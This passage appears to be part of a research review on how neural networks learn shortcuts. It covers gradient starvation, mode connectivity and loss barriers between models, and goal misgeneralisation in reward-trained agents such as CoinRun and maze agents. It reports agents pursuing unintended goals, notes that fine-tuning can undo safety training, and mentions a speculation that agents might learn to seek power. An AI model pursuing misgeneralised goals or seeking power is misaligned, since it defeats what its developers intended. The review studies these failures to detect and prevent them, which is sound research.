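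The central flow closely tracked gradient descent on six kinds of network, although all were small. It was less accurate with large steps, with cross-entropy (the usual classification loss), and with rectifiers, whose output has a kink at zero. Cohen and colleagues derived it informally and only for full-batch training, but developers normally estimate each gradient from a small batch.

Later work has refined the account. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the size of the swings with a separate equation. The size lags behind the sharpness, so the model reproduces the cycles that a central flow averages out. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of each previous step. These include Adam and AdamW, which also scale the step separately for each parameter.

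These theories predict a path through the landscape, but not which rule the network learns along it. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the edge of stability favours some training examples over others. They trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the class boundary, images altered to look extreme, and mislabelled images. When the sharpness first reached the limit, they split the run in two and halved the step size in one branch.

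The branch with larger steps learned the extreme and mislabelled images faster, and the typical and borderline ones more slowly. It learned the extreme images faster because their combined gradient pointed along the steepest direction. When the researchers altered those images by the same amount but in random directions, the advantage mostly disappeared. Under cross-entropy, only the mislabelled images benefited, because the other groups' gradients shrank as the network became confident about them. The effect was weaker with more classes. Step size can affect which examples a network learns first, but fitting unusual examples faster is useful only if their labels are correct.

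### Stronger patterns come first

The order of learning can be calculated exactly in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear neurons. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s.

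In a network with one hidden layer, suitable starting weights let each mode develop separately. Let a be its weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second. The network has learned the mode when ab = s, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the unit of time. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal. Writing u for their product ab, and using du/dt = a·db/dt + b·da/dt, we get

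τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, and both are tiny. It then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. If u starts at u₀, the mode is half learned at time (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1).

For example, suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001. The strong mode is half learned after 1.33τ and the weak one after 3.45τ. When the network has learned 99% of the strong mode, it has learned only about 6% of the weak one. If the learning times are far enough apart, the training loss falls in steps, with a long plateau before each new mode is learned.

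The hidden layer causes these stages. Without it, the equation for each mode would be τ dw/dt = s − w, and every mode would be half learned after 0.69τ whatever its strength.

Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also approximated both linear networks with small random starting weights and a non-linear network trained on the same task. They warn that the match with the non-linear network probably depends on the task. Levine cites a proof by Abbe and colleagues that two-layer non-linear networks also learn in stages when the answer depends on only a few of the inputs. The wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once.

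A deep linear network with a wide enough hidden layer eventually learns every mode, because each mode explains a part of the answer that the others don't. If the hidden layer has only k neurons, the network ends up with only the k strongest modes. In either case, the order in which it learns them depends on how strong they are in the training data, whether or not they hold elsewhere.

### When one cue removes the need for another

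A shortcut and an intended rule usually explain the same part of the answer, so learning one removes the error needed to learn the other. In the earlier example, the weak and strong cues had input values of 1 and 2. Without a hidden layer, gradient descent from zero would take 80% of the output from the strong cue. With a hidden neuron for each cue and starting weights of 0.01, it took about 99%. The strong cue's weights finished growing before the weak cue's had properly started, and by then almost no error was left.

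*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It describes a case where one feature appears in more training examples than another, and the more frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

With the logistic loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. An example therefore contributes one fiftieth as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. If the network reached 0.99 by using a shortcut, further training on that example does little to make it learn anything else.

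*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. In the example with inputs y and 3y, the first input contributes 0.1 to the output. It would contribute 0.5 if the second input were y, and about 0.01 if the second were 10y. The paper proves that starvation occurs when two features have unequal strength and partly overlap across the training examples. The proof covers yes-or-no classification with cross-entropy and weight decay, for networks wide enough that their outputs depend almost linearly on the parameters.

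In an experiment with points in a plane, a small change to the data changed which solution a two-layer network learned. The two classes formed interlocking crescents, and the network at first learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow vertical gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to many of the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

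Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which the paper calls spectral decoupling, did restore it. The penalty stops the network from lowering its loss by becoming ever more confident based on one feature. In the linear approximation, it also removes the interaction through which one feature starves another. However, it encourages the network to use more features without indicating which of them the developers intended. The paper also notes that starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable in use, because it may keep the network from learning weaker features that would cause overfitting.

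Gradient starvation could explain why Wolnitza and Dellen's networks ignored the symbols until some of the training images had a misleading scatter. Examples where the easy cue fails keep producing large gradients until the network learns another way to get them right.

### Grokking

A network that already fits its training data can still change the rule it uses, as happens in grokking. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition can learn to represent numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock, and this method also works for sums outside its training set. Levine distinguishes this delayed generalisation from the staircase in deep linear networks, where the training loss itself falls in steps.

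In the basin-selection account of Cullen and colleagues, the LLC indicates which solution gradient descent should eventually reach, but the time this takes depends on the training dynamics. The free-energy formula doesn't give that time, because it describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed set.

To explain the dynamics, Cullen and colleagues draw on a two-stage description of learning. At first, the output layer fits the training examples using hidden features that have barely changed from their random starting values, and the gradient that reaches the hidden layer mostly reflects details of individual examples. Later, the gradient develops a component that matches the structure of the task, and the hidden features begin to change together. Their analysis includes weight decay, which keeps moving the parameters even when the training error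 is close to zero.

The estimated LLC fell as the network began to generalise, and it also tracked how pronounced grokking was under different training settings. This supports the idea that the network moves between different kinds of solution. But the lower LLC might be a result of the network finding a simpler rule rather than the reason it finds one. The experiments also don't provide a formula for when the move will happen, which a developer would need when deciding when to stop training.

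### How close is gradient descent to Bayesian learning?

The example with inputs y and 3y shows that the answer can depend on the starting weights. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the data restrict the weights to the line of solutions, the posterior probability is 66% for solutions that follow the larger cue on the conflicting input (1, −3) and 34% for those that follow the smaller one. Gradient descent starting from zero weights always reaches a solution that follows the larger cue.

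If we instead draw the starting weights from the prior, gradient descent moves each pair to the nearest point on the line, and its solutions have exactly the posterior distribution. With starting weights a tenth as large, only about one run in 80,000 follows the smaller cue. The landscape is the same in all these cases, and every solution on the line has an LLC of ½, so singular learning theory alone cannot predict the difference in which solutions gradient descent reaches.

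For larger networks, Mingard and colleagues found close agreement between stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and an approximation to Bayesian sampling. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers an explanation, modelling the late stage of SGD as a particle diffusing through a porous material whose pores are regions of low loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much low-loss space there is near a point, and a second number describes how much of that space SGD reaches.

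If SGD settles into a steady distribution within such a region, their theory predicts that this distribution is a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior, meaning that raising the SGD probabilities to some power gives the Bayesian ones. The power depends on how easily SGD can move around the region. SGD and Bayesian learning would then favour the same low-loss settings, but to different degrees.

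To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network on two interlocking crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. They approximated the posterior with a sampler that adds random noise to gradient steps. SGD gave one cluster a higher probability than the posterior did. After they tempered the SGD probabilities, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where 0 means identical. But the tempering depends on a length scale they chose by comparing the theory with the SGD results, so the close match is partly due to fitting.

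The derivation assumes large batches and a steady state, and it does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It also describes SGD's behaviour only after SGD has reached a region. If an early shortcut leads training into one region and the intended rule lies in another, even a good description of the first region won't show how likely training was to reach it.

Levine proposes starting with deep linear networks to close this gap, because both the path of gradient descent and the geometry are explicit in them. The hope is to prove that complexity rises as the loss falls in steps. However, each plateau in the loss lies near a saddle, and the LLC is defined only at minima, so the right measure of complexity is still unknown.

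### The coin level again

In the ten-square level, the linear agent steps right if a + b·d is positive, where d is the distance to the coin. The logistic loss, unlike squared error, keeps falling as the outputs grow, so a and b grow without limit and their starting values eventually stop mattering. As Ranade and Sahai note for classification generally, the weights approach the direction with the widest margin, which is the one that makes the smallest output on the training examples as large as possible for weights of a given overall size.

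For linear policies, the encoding determines the outcome. The smallest output occurs when the coin is one square ahead. If distance is measured in squares, that example has inputs (1, 1), which leads to a = b and an agent that goes to the coin. If distance is measured in level-lengths, the inputs are (1, 0.1), which leads to a = 10b and an agent that always walks right.

Suppose the training data also include a counterexample, a level where the coin is six squares behind the agent and the correct move is left. The agent that measures in squares still approaches a = b. The one that measures in level-lengths approaches b = 4a, so it turns back for a coin three or more squares behind it but walks away from one that is one or two squares behind. If the data also include a coin one square behind, both agents learn to go to the coin wherever it is. How often the counterexamples appear affects only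 how long this takes, because the widest margin depends only on which examples are present.

With a hidden layer, training also changes how the network represents distance, so the encoding it starts with may not determine which solution it reaches. Levine notes that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks lead to the same conclusion as for linear policies, provided that training converges as those theories assume. For networks of finite width, the open problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained agent moves right when the coin is behind it. This probability should depend on the width, the encoding and the fraction of training levels with a randomly placed coin, but the problem is unsolved even when that fraction is zero.

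## Do models that follow different rules sit in separate basins?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules. If each rule had its own basin, developers could tell such models apart from the loss alone, without guessing which inputs would expose the difference. Whether this works depends on whether the path between two solutions is allowed to curve.

### Curved paths connect almost everything

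Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. In the middle of the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the error on ten classes of photographs reached 90%, no better than guessing. They then searched for a path with a single bend, keeping the two ends fixed. They started the bend at the midpoint, then repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend in the direction that lowered the training loss at that point. The finished paths had nearly constant training loss and test error.

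The networks along such a path do not all compute the same function. In one experiment, averaging the predictions of an endpoint and a network 40% of the way along the path reduced errors as much as averaging two independently trained networks. The path also isn't unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks found paths whose bends were 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the networks themselves.

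*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reports similar paths, found with a method from molecular physics. The method treats the path as an elastic band and lets it slide sideways into low-loss regions. The paper proposes that low-loss solutions form one connected region instead of many separate valleys.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier theorem about a class of smooth networks with at least one spare neuron in each layer. In these networks, a zero-loss path connects any two zero-loss solutions, whatever rules they follow, so the existence of a curved path doesn't show whether two solutions follow the same rule. Scimeca and colleagues, for example, found curved paths between networks that used colour and networks that used orientation.

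Without enough neurons, the solution set can split into disconnected pieces. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a finite-width example where different optimisers provably end in different pieces, with a loss barrier between them.

### When does a straight line work?

Straight low-loss lines are rarer, but they do appear between networks that share enough of their training. Frankle and colleagues found them between copies split after the early part of a run. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay in one basin. (Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, general dataset, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.)

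Independently trained networks may have a barrier between them only because they store the same neurons in a different order. This can happen in the earlier network with two hidden neurons and the loss ½(w1·w2 + v1·v2 − 1)². One solution uses only the first neuron, with w1 = w2 = 1, and another uses only the second, with v1 = v2 = 1. Halfway between them, all four weights are ½, so the output is ½ instead of 1 and the loss is 0.125. Swapping the two neurons in one network makes the networks identical and removes the barrier.

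Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that permutation invariance explains nearly all such barriers. The formal version in *REPAIR* (2022) covers only sufficiently wide networks and the solutions that SGD is likely to find.

Testing the conjecture requires finding a good reordering, and ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible reorderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) cycle through the layers, reordering each to make its weights as similar as possible to the other network's, until nothing changes. With methods of this kind, they removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but a barrier remained on ImageNet, a larger photo dataset.

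They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect. Ordinary training doesn't find these solutions, so the absence of barriers must depend on the training method as well as the landscape. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), however, reports notable barriers between convolutional image networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD with large steps finds solutions that differ by more than a reordering.

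Transformers have symmetries besides reordering, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses them to shrink or remove barriers that remain after reordering. In the two-weight network, for example, the barrier of about 300 between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) vanishes if we rescale one solution's weights to match the other's. In a transformer, we can also rotate the internal representation, as long as every layer that reads it undoes the rotation. Mixture-of-experts models divide their work among subnetworks called experts, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) obtains straight connections between such models by matching the experts first.

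Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, apply such changes to both models, adjusting the changes to lower the loss along the line between the two. This brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and left only small barriers for models with billions. The result concerns the loss on text, and two language models could both predict text well and still respond differently to unusual requests.

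### BERT models with different shortcuts

Most of this work measured loss or accuracy on familiar data, without testing which rule each network followed. Juneja and colleagues studied language tasks, for which other researchers had already built challenge sets that expose particular shortcuts. They compared BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in random seed. The seed set the order of the training data and, in two of the three tasks, the starting weights of a new final layer.

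In the main task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that answers yes whenever the two sentences share their words gets the second pair wrong. The challenge set HANS contains many such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on these HANS cases and the five that did worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along the straight lines between models in the same group, but usually rose along the lines between models in different groups. All ten models shared the same pretraining, so they should have been in one basin if the result of Neyshabur and colleagues held for text.

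To sort all the models into groups, the researchers needed a measure of how well two models are connected. The loss barrier can miss a ridge in the middle of a line if the loss is high at both ends. Suppose the loss along a line falls from 0.6 to 0.2, climbs to 0.4 at the midpoint, falls to 0.2 again and returns to 0.6. The barrier between the ends is zero even though a ridge separates the two low points.

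The convexity gap is the largest barrier between any two points on the line:

CG(A, B) = max over s and t of barrier(θ_s, θ_t), where θ_t = (1 − t)A + tB

and s and t both lie between 0 and 1. In the example the gap is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues estimated it from the loss at intervals of a tenth of the line, on 512 random examples. They then applied a clustering method that puts models with small gaps between them in the same group. It found two groups for each task.

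| Task | Ordinary score, larger and smaller cluster | Challenge score, larger and smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 84.4%, 83.9% | 30.1%, 9.6% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? (F1) | 0.879, 0.872 | 0.436, 0.424 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? (Matthews correlation) | 0.601, 0.600 | 0.537, 0.576 |

F1 and Matthews correlation are accuracy-like scores on which 1 is perfect. The smaller MNLI cluster had 12 models. On CoLA, one of 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps and did better than every other model on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

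Neither MNLI cluster had learned the intended rule. Even the larger one got about 70% of these HANS cases wrong. Its models also tended to use a different shortcut, treating any complete phrase inside the first sentence as true. For example, they would conclude from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked. Models in the smaller cluster did better on sentences like this, apparently because they made little use of sentence structure. The barrier therefore separated a shortcut based on structure from one based on shared words.

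Sharpness, measured as how far the loss could rise within a tiny region around each MNLI model, was a poor predictor of which rule the model followed. It predicted accuracy on HANS much less well than cluster membership did. A method that sought flat solutions would therefore have had little basis for favouring one cluster over the other.

During fine-tuning, some QQP models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one. Those near the smaller cluster's centre moved further in, so training them for longer would probably not have changed the rule they followed. If this is common, developers could detect a bad run early and restart it.

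Gradient descent did not leave the basins in these runs, but low-loss routes out may still exist. Juneja and colleagues searched for curved paths between MNLI models from the two groups and found them easily. Ordinary loss stayed almost constant along these paths, while performance on HANS fell below that of the models at either end.

### Different rules or different quality?

A sceptic could say that the barriers only separate better models from slightly worse ones, which do worse on everything. Juneja and colleagues take this objection seriously because the clusters also differ in ordinary performance. On MNLI the difference is only half a percentage point, but that is 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger cluster. The 20-point difference on HANS is 1.9 times the standard deviation for that test. On QQP the difference is 7 standard deviations in ordinary performance and 2.4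 on the challenge set, so the clusters match ordinary performance more closely. The researchers accept that word order, which the challenge set tests, may not be the real difference between the QQP clusters.

The objection that one cluster is simply worse is weaker for MNLI, because the smaller cluster did better on the cases about phrases. The two clusters also overlap less on HANS than on ordinary accuracy. Quality explains the CoLA model even less well, since its ordinary score was typical, but it is only one model.

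Distance in parameter space predicted the MNLI models' behaviour about as well as the convexity gap. Models in different clusters are further apart, so following a different rule may be associated with that distance rather than with the ridge between them. Unmatched neurons are a less likely explanation, because the researchers tried to align the neurons within each part of the network and found that they already matched, as expected after shared pretraining. The researchers did not try the wider set of transformer symmetries that later work uses.

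The clusters also depend on how the models were trained. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, did much better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between its models were about as high as those between BERT models. The BERT clusters mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the final layer alone before fine-tuning the rest. Training only the final layer is a convex problem with no separate valleys, so every run begins full fine-tuning from nearly the same place.

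### A planted cue

Juneja and colleagues had to infer the rules from challenge sets, whereas Lubana and colleagues planted a known shortcut by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs in a position that indicated the correct class. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. Moving the box makes a network that uses it fail but doesn't affect one that uses the photograph.

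Researchers trained one network on images with boxes and another on images without them. Both did well on images with boxes. A curved path of low loss connected the two networks, but the straight line between them crossed a region of higher loss, even after the researchers matched the networks' neurons.

Based on such results, they conjecture that two solutions must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line connects them, after allowing for symmetries. Their main theorem goes in the opposite direction, stating that in a simplified network with one hidden layer, models that rely on cues of different complexity cannot be connected by such a line. The conjecture therefore rests mainly on experiments.

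Next, they fine-tuned networks that used the box on images without boxes. With small or medium steps, the fine-tuned network usually remained connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and went on using the box. With large steps, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped using the box. Small steps also changed the mechanism when the box had indicated the correct label in every training image, because those networks had learned nothing useful about the photographs and had to learn something new.

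A linear model shows why fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a shortcut. In the example with inputs y and 3y, gradient descent reached the weights (0.1, 0.3). Suppose the second input is the shortcut, and we fine-tune on clean examples, where that input is zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to that weight's input, so the second weight never moves, while the first rises from 0.1 to 1. The model is now perfect on clean examples. But on the conflicting input (1, −3) its output is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the shortcut still cancels nine tenths of the right answer. Fixing this takes examples where the shortcut is present and wrong. Fine-tuning can undo safety training, so wanted behaviour is not necessarily as durable as this shortcut.

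### Training a barrier on purpose

If a barrier goes with a change of mechanism, creating one might force a change. Lubana and colleagues call their method connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT. It needs the original data with the cue and a small clean set without it, and it minimises the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss on the clean images.
2. A barrier term, |1 − L|, where L is the loss on images with the cue at a random point on the line between the current and original weights. It is smallest when L is 1, so it pushes the loss between the two networks up to that level.
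3. An invariance term, which measures how far the network's average internal representation of each class differs between images with and without the cue.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 80% of the images and then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images. In the last column, only the box indicates the class, so a network that ignores it should score about 10%.

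| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, random photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small steps | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, medium steps | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| CBFT without invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

Testing only on clean images would reveal almost no difference between these networks. After CBFT, the box no longer affects the network's predictions. In this task, either extra term alone produces most of that effect, so the result is only modest evidence that the barrier matters.

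Results on two other tasks show the effect of each term. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without the barrier term scored 95% when only the box indicated the right class, compared with 28% for the full method. In a task where the cue was an attached picture of clothing, a network trained without the invariance term scored 71% without the cue and only 20% with a correct one. It had learned to go against the cue, which satisfies the barrier term because that term requires only a mechanism different from the shortcut.

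CBFT doesn't always completely remove a model's reliance on a shortcut. On CIFAR-100, models fine-tuned with the full method still scored 69% with a correct box and 35% without one. Developers also need to know the shortcut well enough to collect data without it, so they can't use CBFT against a shortcut nobody has noticed.

### What can a barrier reveal?

If two models share their pretraining, or researchers have carefully matched their symmetries, a barrier between them is a reason to suspect that they follow different rules, but it isn't proof. The matching may have failed, and the RoBERTa models had barriers without any clear split in behaviour. A barrier also doesn't show which model follows the intended rule, if either does. Researchers could interpret the clusters in the MNLI experiment only because HANS already existed.

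The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence. If a model's outputs depend linearly on its parameters, a straight line between two solutions can never have a barrier under the usual losses, even if the solutions follow different rules. The output halfway along the line is the average of the two solutions' outputs, and because these losses are convex, its loss is at most the average of their losses. The straight line from the intended rule at (1, 0) to the shortcut at (0, 1) was one such case, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception to the pattern they found. Fine-tuning that changes a large network only slightly may keep it close to this linear regime, so two fine-tuned models could differ in an important way with no barrier between them.

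*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) averages the weights of two large language models, an "Instruct" model and a "Thinking" model that reasons before it answers. It argues that the averaged models behave well because no significant barrier separates the original two. Yet the two original models behave quite differently. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that successful merging depends on how far models share underlying mechanisms as well as on the height of the barrier between them.

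A developer with many fine-tuned copies of a model could still use loss barriers to choose which copies to compare first. To find out what the copies do differently, the developer would then need inputs on which they disagree. The developer would also need to test copies with no barrier between them.

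## What goals do agents trained by reward pick up, and in what order?

Most of the networks compared so far learned from a fixed set of examples. An agent trained by reward learns from the results of its own actions, so the rule it currently follows affects what it can learn next. Its final goal may depend on which goals it picked up earlier in training.

### How often does the coin have to move?

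Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. The agents learned from this variety how to avoid enemies and obstacles in new levels, but they didn't learn to pursue the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to go for the coin, and moving it in more levels strengthened the effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and their agents learned to collect it wherever it was.

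Even agents that had only seen the coin at the far right were not completely indifferent to it. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would hit it if it were invisible. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than that.

Relying on location was harder to unlearn in a maze game where a mouse had always found cheese in the top-right corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

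An agent can also learn more than one goal. These agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and training steers the actor towards moves that the critic rates highly. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

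Langosco and colleagues report that each unintended goal their agents learned was consistent across random seeds. In one experiment, they trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. When offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in their random seed. An agent's preference seemed to depend mainly on which channel it had used to detect the yellow line. This explanation is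 incomplete, since an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

Exceptions were rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a developer who trains ten copies has about a 2% chance of seeing such an agent.

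### When the learner makes its own data

Suppose an agent in the ten-square level has learned to move right and steps left only 1% of the time. It stands on square 7, and the coin is on square 3. If developers train it to imitate correct play, this level immediately produces a large correction. If it learns only from reward, it has to reach the coin before it can learn from it, and the chance that its next four steps are all to the left is one in 100 million. Developers usually reduce this problem by encouraging agents to try varied actions.

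*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses this effect in a simple problem where each situation has one correct action. Let u be the probability that the agent takes it. When the network learns from labelled examples with cross-entropy, the size of its update is proportional to 1 − u. When it learns from reward, the update is proportional to u(1 − u), because the agent earns a reward only when it acts correctly. If u is 0.01, the update from reward is 100 times smaller than the update from labelled examples.

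The extra factor of u can make learning stall. Suppose two situations have different correct actions, and the network has a shared parameter that makes one of the actions more likely in both. Improving in one situation can then make the agent worse in the other. Once the agent has mastered one situation, both updates are close to zero, because 1 − u is close to zero in the mastered situation and u is close to zero in the other. The agent is then near a saddle, and its performance hardly changes for a long time.

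For agents that start by performing badly, more than half of the possible starting directions lead into a region where the agent improves in only one situation. With eight situations, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues used labelled examples, gave each situation its own parameters, or collected data by acting at random.

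Deep linear networks also learn in stages, in an order that depends on how strong each pattern is in fixed data. For agents trained by reward, the order also depends on what the agent already does well. So an agent that earns most of its reward by running right may take a long time to learn from the few levels where that fails.

### The regret landscape

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extend singular learning theory to agents trained by reward, replacing loss with regret. The regret G(w) of a policy with parameters w is the best achievable average return minus the policy's own average return. The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for less.

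Ordinary Bayesian learning updates the prior with probabilities, but a reward isn't a probability. The researchers instead multiply the prior by e^(−nβG_n(w)), where n is the number of episodes, G_n(w) is the regret estimated from them, and β is a positive constant. They then rescale the results to add up to one and call this a generalised posterior.

Earlier versions of the agent may have produced some of the episodes, so a plain average would give the regret of those versions. The estimate therefore weights each episode by how likely its actions are under the policy being evaluated, relative to the policy that produced it. For example, suppose an episode consists of three steps to the right, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.9 under the one being evaluated. The episode's weight is (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8.

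Elliott and colleagues prove that the free-energy formula holds for this posterior, with a local learning coefficient (LLC) that describes the regret landscape. Until there are enough episodes, a simple policy can therefore have more posterior probability than a more complex one with lower regret.

The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This is true if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the proof needs a further condition, which someone must check in each case. A policy that goes wrong on a few training levels is at best locally optimal, so the proof covers it only if this condition holds.

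To test the theory, the researchers trained a network to move a mouse to cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In their main example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes (about a third, according to one caption in the paper) and in a random square in the rest. The agent typically went through three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
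| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Between phases, regret fell and the estimated LLC rose, both sharply. The LLC estimates varied a good deal across the 25 runs, with standard deviations of 47 in phase 2 and 85 in phase 3. Late in phase 3, the LLC slowly fell while the policy hardly changed, so the network seems to have developed simpler ways to produce the same behaviour.

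The less agents discounted later rewards, the longer they took to leave phase 1, because wasted steps reduced their return less. When discounting was weakest and the cheese was placed randomly in at least 60% of episodes, agents skipped phase 2 and went directly to the cheese.

The plateaus alone are weak evidence for the theory, because the agents learned from their own actions, and Schaul and colleagues' account, which doesn't involve the LLC, also predicts plateaus in that case. The theory's more specific prediction was that the LLC would rise at each transition, and it did. However, a more discriminating policy might have a higher LLC whatever caused the network to learn it. Elliott and colleagues also say that nobody has yet worked out how the generalised posterior relates to gradient descent.

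### Stopping at the corner

A phase 2 mouse finds the cheese whenever it is in the corner. When the cheese is in a random square, the mouse finds it only if it is neither below nor to the right of the starting position, which happens 29% of the time. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping training in phase 2 would have resulted in goal misgeneralisation.

We can use their figures to estimate how long phase 2 should last under the theory. In the main example, a mouse that follows the phase 2 policy exactly earns about 0.37 less per episode than an optimal one, and the two policies' LLCs differ by about 203. If β is 1 and the smaller terms cancel, the posterior switches to the optimal policy after about 4,600 episodes. If the cheese were randomly placed in only 1% of episodes and the LLCs stayed the same, the switch would take about 420,000 episodes. If the cheese were always in the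 corner, both policies would earn the full reward, and the posterior would favour the simpler one however long training continued.

The comparison between these numbers is more meaningful than the numbers themselves. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying β by ten, so the number of episodes depends on the arbitrary choice of units for reward.

On this account, an agent may stop improving for a long time without having settled on its final goal. Its behaviour could then change abruptly with further training, for better or worse. If training ends during this plateau, developers get the simpler policy, and they can't tell from a flat reward curve whether more training would have produced a better one.

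Elliott and colleagues speculate that something similar could lead agents to seek power. For an agent trained in many environments, gathering resources everywhere might be simpler to learn than a separate policy for each one. Their experiment doesn't test this.

### Goals that outlast their training

The cheese experiment kept the task the same throughout, but developers often change it between training stages. An agent might then replace its old goal with the new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents had one goal, such as a red cross, and others had two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

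The researchers trained 298 agents on what they count as 190 distinct training pipelines, or sequences of stages. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The pairs included colours and shapes that the agent had never had as a goal.

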